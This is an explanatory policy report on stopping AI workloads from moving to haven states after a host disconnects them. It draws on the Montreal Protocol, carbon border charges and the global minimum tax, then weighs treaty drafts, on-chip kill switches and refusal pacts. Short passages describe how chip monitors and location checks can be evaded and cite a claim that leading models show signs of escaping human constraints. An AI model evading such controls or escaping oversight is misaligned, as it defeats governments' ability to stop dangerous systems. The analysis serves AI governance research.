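A haven state accepts displaced work because the work brings in money. Governments faced the same problem when they restricted ozone-destroying chemicals, carbon emissions and tax avoidance by multinational companies, all since the 1980s. Each time, they feared that the activity would move to states that did not take part.

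### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production and use. Without further rules, a CFC maker could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold its output back to members.

The treaty's *Article 4*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC production technology and give no new subsidies for exporting equipment that would help a non-member produce CFCs. A non-member that proved it was meeting the treaty's limits could keep trading, so states did not lose access merely for failing to sign.

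Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, stresses that the Montreal Protocol limited consumption as well as production. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that closed its factory and imported the same amount did not reduce its consumption. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the computing that residents buy from abroad, since they could otherwise import the service that their government had just shut down.

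Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Barrett notes that members never had to impose its trade restrictions, because the threat of them was enough.

### Why joining became the better choice

The trade ban made each state's choice depend on how many others had joined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 21 identical states. Joining leaves a state 4 points worse off, after counting the gains from its own cuts but before counting trade. The ban stops members and non-members from trading these goods with each other, and a state loses 1 point for each state it can no longer trade them with.

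| Other states that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 11 | 13 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |

Once more than 12 other states have joined the agreement, every remaining state does better by joining too. Reaching that number is difficult because the first few members would lose most of their trade.

A minimum-participation clause solves this by keeping a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. In the example, if the clause requires 14 ratifications, no state pays anything until 13 others have ratified. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, according to the treaty text published by Qanoon, an Omani legal site. It met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. The consumption condition mattered more, because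 11 small countries could have ratified and left most of the trade outside.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that the negotiators set this minimum with the tipping point in mind. Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016) provides some statistical support for the tipping, using ratification dates to estimate how one ratification affected the next. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner found that early members drew others in because of the trade restriction.

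They also ran a laboratory experiment in which players could link trade to contributions to a public good. Groups tried this more often when any single player could impose the link, but they also failed more often. Requiring a majority large enough to pass the tipping point led to fewer attempts but left groups better off overall.

A minimum-participation clause achieves much less if countries lose nothing by staying out. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also needed a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, but it had no trade penalty, and Barrett finds that the clause did little to change behaviour. The clause may even have strengthened the bargaining position of states whose ratification the others needed. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb in return for joining.

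### Whether cheap substitutes explain the result

Montreal may have succeeded because ozone was an easy problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages, including scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. It also cites calculations that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states would have gained by acting alone. Such states would not need a tipping point to act. Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed.

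Cheap substitutes probably explain why the first large states were willing to act, but they don't fully explain why others joined. China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs through a Multilateral Fund. If replacing CFCs had cost nothing, neither would have needed the money. The threat of a trade ban had not been enough to bring them in, perhaps because both had large markets at home. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, a small sum for closing off the two most important places where production might have moved.

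### Carbon leakage in models and in practice

Carbon emissions come from nearly every industry, and no treaty bans trade with countries that fail to cut them. Many governments instead run emissions trading systems, in which a firm needs a permit for each tonne it emits. These governments fear that steel or cement production will move to places where emitting is free.

Modelled estimates of this leakage vary widely. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found leakage rates from −8.25% to 90% across 25 modelling studies, with a mean of about 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell abroad, for example because cleaner technology spread. Leakage can also happen without any factory moving, because when regulated countries burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

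Wider participation greatly reduces leakage. Each additional 10% of world emissions covered lowered the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

The German Environment Agency (2026) reports that studies of what actually happened have mostly found limited leakage. It attributes this to low carbon prices and government measures to protect exposed industries, and adds that factories are hard to move. Chen and colleagues found that some investment had moved away from the EU system and China's pilot systems, but the evidence on trade in goods was mixed.

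The EU has protected exposed industries mainly by giving them free permits. A steelmaker that gets most of its permits free has little reason to leave, so measured leakage is low partly because governments made this concession. A host state that disconnects an AI facility offers the operator no such relief. Low carbon leakage is therefore weak evidence that little AI work would move, even though data centers, like steel mills, are hard to relocate.

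Thie, Görlach and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the competitive situation and the carbon leakage risk*, separate two decisions that leakage studies often combine. A company shifting production between existing factories considers current costs, while one choosing where to build also considers future policy. They argue that the Paris Agreement of 2015 gave investors some warning, because nearly every country now has a climate target. A country with a strict target must also offset any emissions it attracts by cutting more elsewhere in its economy. AI havens face no comparable limit. If each state had a cap on its total AI computing, work that moved to a state would have to displace other work there.

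### How the EU's border charge works

The EU is replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The charge began on 1 January 2026 and, according to S&P Global, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity. According to ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, a company that imports at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and surrender a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide.

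CBAM certificates cost the same as permits in the EU's own market. The price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36, according to EY's *The CBAM certificate price for the first quarter of 2026*. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, according to Mondaq. They can also deduct an allowance for the free permits that EU producers still receive.

For now, that allowance removes most of the charge. Suppose a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, and the EU's benchmark for free permits is 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 EU producers get 97.5% of the benchmark free, so the importer pays for

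2 − (0.975 × 1.4) = 0.635 tonnes, or about €48

Without the allowance, it would pay €151. An importer of cleaner steel that exactly matched the benchmark would pay less than €3. The charge rises as the EU phases out the free permits by 2034.

It is too early to measure the effect on leakage. According to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026), importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027 and need not surrender any for 2026 imports until 30 September 2027.

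Even a well-designed border charge may do little to cut emissions abroad. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that the best possible carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of the reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon price could. One reason is that much of the world's carbon comes from goods that are never traded across borders. Another is that their model taxes imports on an industry's average emissions, which gives a single factory no reason to cut its own. This second reason applies less to the EU, where importers can declare a particular factory's emissions. But the EU's charge is mainly meant to protect its producers from being undercut, and it could do that while barely changing what other countries emit.

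### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

A border charge makes an importer pay for the carbon in its goods. The economist William Nordhaus instead proposed penalizing countries that stay out of a "climate club". Club members would all charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, simulated whether 15 countries and regions would join a climate club under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on non-members. None joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. In one example, joining without tariffs cost the United States $8.2 billion a year, but with a 4% tariff on non-members it was $44.1 billion better off as a member.

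The club largely failed when it demanded a carbon price of $100. Cutting emissions then cost so much that most countries preferred to pay the tariff unless it was 10%, the highest rate tested. The penalty has to grow with the sacrifice that members demand. Closing a profitable AI facility is a large sacrifice, so a small general tariff would probably not persuade a haven state to do it. Losing access to advanced chips would be a more serious penalty for a state that wants to host AI.

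Nordhaus assumed that trade law would forbid outsiders to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since the expectation of retaliation is usually what keeps countries from imposing tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders retaliate and still find that a club can attract every country, but the size of the emissions cut depends on who founds it. A club founded by the EU and the United States could cut world emissions by 18.6%. Adding China as a founder would raise that to 28%, about two-thirds of the ideal reduction. No government has yet tested a club of this kind.

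### A minimum tax that other states can collect

Companies can move profits more easily than factories. A drug company can place its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, so that it reports profit where it has few employees. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

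Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects €5 million, €10 million less than the 15% minimum. The haven can collect the missing €10 million with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If Germany had not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates could collect it through their own taxes on the group. As long as one of these governments applies the rules, the group pays €15 million.

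A haven that keeps its 5% rate therefore gives up €10 million in tax and no longer attracts the group. Many low-tax places responded by raising their own taxes, without tariff threats or payments to make them cooperate. Ireland, Singapore and the UAE introduced domestic top-up taxes, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, adopted one of 15% from 2025. The system also works without every country joining, provided that most large groups have a parent or a substantial business in a participating country.

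The minimum tax is lighter on profits backed by real investment. In 2026 a group can exclude from the top-up tax an amount of profit equal to 7.4% of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country, plus a share of its payroll there. The 7.4% falls to 5% by 2033. A data center worth $10 billion could exclude about $740 million of profit in 2026. The tax makes it harder to move profits on paper, but a host state can still use low taxes to attract AI facilities.

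### The 2026 exemption for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted its rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered higher taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the rules to American multinationals. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

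American groups still owe any domestic top-up tax that a haven charges, but other governments can no longer collect top-up tax on profits the haven leaves untaxed. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it averages those profits across countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 30% and another $100 million in a haven that charges nothing. Its average rate is 15%, just over the roughly 14% above which the American minimum tax adds nothing. The profit in the haven can therefore go untaxed, whereas under the original rules other states could have collected up to $15 million on it.

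The exemption therefore weakens a haven's reason to keep its top-up tax. A haven that hosts mainly American groups could repeal the tax and become attractive to them again. But if it also hosts German groups, Germany would then collect the top-up tax on those groups.

The United States' threat of retaliation worked because the country is such an important market and investor, which supports Barrett and Dannenberg's doubts about climate clubs. An agreement that relied on home states to restrain their AI companies abroad would be weak if the United States did not join. But the exemption left each state free to tax American companies on its own territory, and a host state's power to disconnect a facility also comes from its authority over its own territory.

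### What carries over to AI facilities

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty would be easiest to copy for chips, which a haven needs to expand. Its restrictions on production technology could be copied for chipmaking technology, since a haven that cannot buy chips may try to make them. But an AI service can reach foreign customers over a network connection, whereas CFCs had to be shipped across a border.

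All three efforts were slow. The Montreal Protocol entered into force more than 15 months after it was signed. If AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would more than triple in that time. The minimum tax took more than two years to begin, and the EU will take eight years to replace free permits with its border charge. Damage from CFCs and carbon builds up over decades, so a delay of a year or two was tolerable. If an AI workload can restart abroad in days, governments would have to agree on the penalty for countries that accept it before anyone disconnects a facility.

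Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was detectable in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and in 2019 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Large AI facilities are also easy to find, but nobody can tell from outside which model is running, so a treaty that closed whole facilities would be much easier to check than one that banned a single dangerous workload.

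An AI agreement has the advantage of needing only a few essential states. Kunreuther (2011) describes a "tipping set", a group whose change of policy is enough to bring in everyone else. The United States and China contain about 82% of the world's AI computing, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. However, copying Montreal's minimum-participation clause would be a mistake. The United States, with 72%, could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and the treaty could then take effect without China. Because China has only about 10%, its membership would be essential only if the threshold exceeded 90%, and a group of smaller states could then block the treaty as well. Naming both countries as required members would be simpler.

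Taxing an activity also differs from stopping it. In the three-state example, state C stayed open when each displaced unit earned it 1.5 points. If other states could take slightly more than half of that income, C would rather close. A smaller levy would raise money and leave every unit running. A levy can be acceptable for carbon or profits, where a partial reduction is worth having, but the owner of a dangerous workload might pay it and keep running the workload.

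The Montreal Protocol comes closer to what a host state would want, because it ended nearly all production of CFCs. But it allowed exceptions for essential uses, and manufacturers went on putting CFCs in asthma inhalers for years. Those small quantities did the ozone layer little harm, whereas an exception for one copy of a dangerous AI model could undo the whole agreement if that copy could spread again.

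## Proposals for joint action against AI facilities

Governments have no agreement that would stop an AI workload from moving when a host state disconnects it. Researchers have drafted several. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Its 15 articles are meant to keep anyone from building an AI capable of doing so. Scher and colleagues think acting alone would gain little. They estimate that a pause by the United States might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

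### A treaty led by the United States and China

The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little below what leading models used in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities it has declared to the treaty's technical staff. Inspectors then check what the chips are being used for with cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs. If they can't tell, the chips must stay off. Members must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips.

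Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-members. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban that too. Against a state that keeps developing dangerous AI, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

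These rules would help a host state that acts first, because they would keep machines from leaving and deny a haven state new ones. They would do much less to stop a finished model from running elsewhere. The draft lets existing models keep running, so if one member disconnected such a model, other members could keep serving its customers. The trillion-parameter model in earlier examples needs only 13 H100s, so a copy could run legally outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to cause a catastrophe just by running would require more invasive controls.

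The draft also leaves two of the first mover's problems unsolved. It sets no minimum number of members, so a state could join and find that few others were bound by it. It offers compensation to chip owners but none to governments that lose tax revenue or services. Initially, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the treaty. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but both countries would have to approve it.

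### Permission from two governments

The draft requires training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations to have written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either can refuse. This would remove the reason to move a training run from one member to another, because the same two governments would have to approve it at the new site.

Requiring approval from two inspectors catches more dangerous runs but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each inspector recognises a dangerous run 70% of the time and refuses a harmless one 10% of the time, independently of the other. A dangerous run then gets past both inspectors 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% for a single inspector. The share of harmless runs blocked rises from 10% to 19%.

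An inspector could also refuse a harmless run to slow a rival country down. The rival could do the same in return, which should discourage such refusals but could also end with both countries refusing every run. The draft limits the damage by letting the technical staff exempt safe uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

### Chips that other governments can switch off

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so some proposals would build the controls into the chips. In one design, each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks as it calculates, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it receives a new licence. Scher and colleagues suggest that each licence could require approval from several governments. They also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

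With either device, a first mover that held the necessary keys would not have to persuade other governments to follow. In the three-state example, A could stop all 100 units itself. But B and C would each lose 30 points without having chosen to, and in a false alarm the three states would lose a total of 90 points. Few governments would accept that risk unless they already feared the AI more than each other.

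The hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most, including built-in enforcement, are also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and these are among the least mature.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring to find large computing sites | Currently deployable |
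| Software that recognises training jobs | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Meters on the chip that count calculations | Requires research and development |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

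Tying chips to a location has similar limits. Scher and colleagues note that a software update could make some existing chips report where they are, but owners could skip the update and a capable government could probably defeat it. Location tracking would therefore work better against smugglers than against a haven state that wanted to host the workloads. It also would not stop an operator from copying model weights to chips already abroad.

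Older chips would remain a problem even after new ones had locks. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would provide only 16% of it after two years. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could hold about 1.5 million copies of the trillion-parameter model.

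### Alliances to build capacity and share it

In Carnegie's proposal, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy instead want a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure faster than authoritarian states, mainly by speeding up permits and grid connections. Using a financial model, they estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

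If one ally disconnected a facility, more capacity among the others would make leakage worse, because they would have more room for the displaced work. They would have to agree separately to refuse it. Joint safety research and common standards for reporting incidents are smaller parts of the plan, but they would help a first mover more. Allies that had already seen the same incident reports would need less persuading. But the coalition excludes China, which could still take work displaced from a small host.

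Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes agreements, modeled on the International Energy Agency, to guarantee countries' access to AI and make it harder for a foreign government or company to cut them off. Industrial countries created the agency after the 1973 oil crisis, and its members hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies are disrupted.

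Such an arrangement could also support a state that disconnects a facility. If A's partners supplied enough emergency computing to restore more than 10 of the 30 points A loses, A would gain by acting alone. Unlike oil, idle chips lose value quickly, so members would do better to promise to interrupt low-priority work in an emergency than to keep chips in reserve. They would also have to make sure that the emergency computing did not run the model that A had shut down.

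A guarantee of access could equally prevent a disconnection. The article recommends that countries place some of their computing in trusted foreign states, with guarantees of continuity, and cites a 2025 agreement for France to host a one-gigawatt data center for the UAE. A host that had given such a guarantee might break it by cutting the power. Such an agreement would therefore need an exception for dangerous workloads and a way to decide when it applied.

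### Four ways to change the first mover's choice

None of these proposals was designed around the losses of a host state that acts first. Four mechanisms address those losses more directly. The table applies each mechanism to the three-state example, where state A closes 50 units and 60% of those units move to states B and C.

| Device | Harm A removes alone | A's cost | A's result if nobody follows |
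|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| B and C refuse displaced work | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Others pay A 11 points | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| No state closes until all three have joined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The operator must stop its whole fleet | 40 | 30 | +10 |

The fleet order's result depends on who is assumed to take the displaced work. Under the clause that binds all three states, A gains nothing if the others stay out, but it no longer risks losing 10 points. If all three join, each gains 70 points.

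### Refusing displaced work

B and C could promise in advance to turn away any work that A displaces. Leakage would then fall to zero, and A would gain 20 points without anyone else closing a facility. The promise is fairly easy to make because B and C give up only business they do not yet have.

The pact could make B and C less likely to follow A. In the original example, they followed partly because A's units had moved to them, which gave them more harm to remove. Under the pact, B would only break even by closing its 30 units and C would lose 10 points by closing its 20, so the operation could settle at 50 units. Without the pact, A gains 70 points if both follow and loses 10 if neither does. On average, that is better than the certain 20 points A gains under the pact when the probability of being followed is above 37.5%. A government confident of being followed might therefore do better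 without the pact. If the full harm persists until the last unit closes, A gains nothing from the pact alone.

Verification is the hardest part of joint action, because a host state cannot easily tell which model its customers are running. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, but only on cooperative systems, and the software does not identify the model. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it correctly flags 19 training runs and wrongly flags 49 other jobs.

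B and C could refuse all large new contracts from the affected operator for a few months, so that they would not need to identify the model. They could use billing records to check compliance, although an operator might contract through other companies. The refusal would also block harmless work, so it would need a time limit.

A state may also profit by breaking the pact or staying out of it. If C took all 30 displaced units at 1.5 points each, it would earn 45 points and suffer 30 points of extra harm, for a net gain of 15. To deter C, the other states would have to threaten a penalty of more than 15 points, such as an end to chip sales.

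### Paying the first mover

A payment of more than 10 points makes it worthwhile for A to act alone. B and C can gain from paying it, because A's closure spares each of them 20 points of harm. But each would rather let the other pay. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on fixed shares before any emergency, as rich countries did when they funded poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol.

Critics could also object that payment rewards false alarms. A government might exaggerate a danger to collect the money, or host a risky facility in the hope that others will pay to close it. Paying only part of the loss weakens both incentives. For example, if A lost 30 points from a closure and received 11 in payment, a false alarm would still leave it 19 points worse off.

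Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt facility with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A compensation fund would need up to $2.4 billion to replace a year of that revenue, more than rich countries had paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund by July 2007. Most of the revenue belongs to the operator, so a fund that covered only the host state's lost taxes and emergency services would need much less.

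### Binding everyone at once

Under a minimum-participation clause like the Montreal Protocol's, but requiring all three states to join, all the units close together. None has time to move, so C does not become attached to displaced work.

The number of states required for the clause to take effect makes a large difference. If two were enough, and A and B closed their 80 units together, 48 of those units would move to C. A and B would each end up only 2 points ahead, while C would gain 104 points, 32 from the reduction in harm and 72 from its new business. C would gain only 70 points if all three states closed their units, so it would stay out. If the clause required all three states, C would gain nothing by staying out, so it would join.

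A binding clause also makes false alarms much more damaging. If the danger has probability q of being real, closing everything is worthwhile for each state only when 100q is greater than 30, or q is above 30%. Governments could lower that threshold by starting with a short pause. If each state loses 3 points from a pause that lets inspectors establish for certain whether the danger is real, pausing is worthwhile when 70q is greater than 3, or q is above about 4%. Real inspections would be less conclusive, but the calculation shows why the first step should be reversible with little loss.

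Rival states will suspect each other's motives. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take warnings about dangerous AI seriously but should not use them to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. If the United States and its allies could trigger a shutdown by majority vote, China would have good reason to fear that they would use this power to close Chinese facilities. Requiring consent from both Washington and Beijing would address that fear, but either government could then block a justified shutdown.

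### Stopping an operator's whole fleet

A large operator can move a displaced workload among its own facilities. Suppose 20 of the 30 units leaving A would move within the same company and the other 10 would go to competitors. An order to stop the workload at all the operator's facilities blocks those 20 units and reduces leakage from 60% to 20%. A then removes 40 points of harm and has a net gain of 10. Any units the operator was already running in B and C would stop too.

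The United States could give Anthropic such an order in June because it is the company's home state. A host state could instead grant an operating permit only if the company promises to stop everywhere, but a company would be more likely to accept this condition from a large market than from a small one.

The main objection to a fleet-wide stop is sovereignty, because the stop could end a service that hospitals in B depend on without the agreement of B's government. Home and host states could settle the conditions in advance, including how much warning B gets and how hospitals switch to a safer model. Exempting the hospitals would leave copies of the dangerous model running.

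A home state could also cut off a rival and call it a safety measure. Just Security's article describes this kind of pressure as AI coercion. The agreement could discourage it by requiring the operator to stop the model in its home state too, so that a false claim would deprive the home state's companies of the service. This requirement does not work at all for open-weight models.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

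A first mover also has to estimate how the American and Chinese governments would respond. Both took AI risk more seriously in public during 2026, but neither promised to close a facility if the other did.

In July, Xi Jinping called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, Xinhua reported, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai. In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help a state preparing to disconnect a facility share evidence, but only those two countries have access to it.

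Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. But he opposed global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

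The clearest commitment was on military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition would not affect this agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement is weak evidence that either government would follow a first mover in closing AI facilities, because it does not require them to give up computing power, as closures would.

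China's strongest warning came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, and that no country could control these risks alone. A government that believes this has a reason to support another state's shutdown of AI facilities.

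The rest of the essay gives less reason to expect that. It criticised unilateral export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations, so China would probably resist a refusal pact that relied on American chip controls. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website suggested starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also defended each country's right to choose how it regulates AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the essay does not call for slowing AI down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

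Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and seen calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Yet China's own AI safety framework warns that AI development may begin to accelerate itself. Beijing may therefore respond better to evidence its own experts can check than to an American request.

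These statements should somewhat raise the probability a first mover assigns to other states following it if an AI has already attacked people in several countries. They are much weaker evidence about whether either government would close profitable facilities because another state had issued a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreement there to share evidence before a shutdown, and to refuse displaced work while both sides examined that evidence, would be a much better guide for a host state than another general promise of human control.
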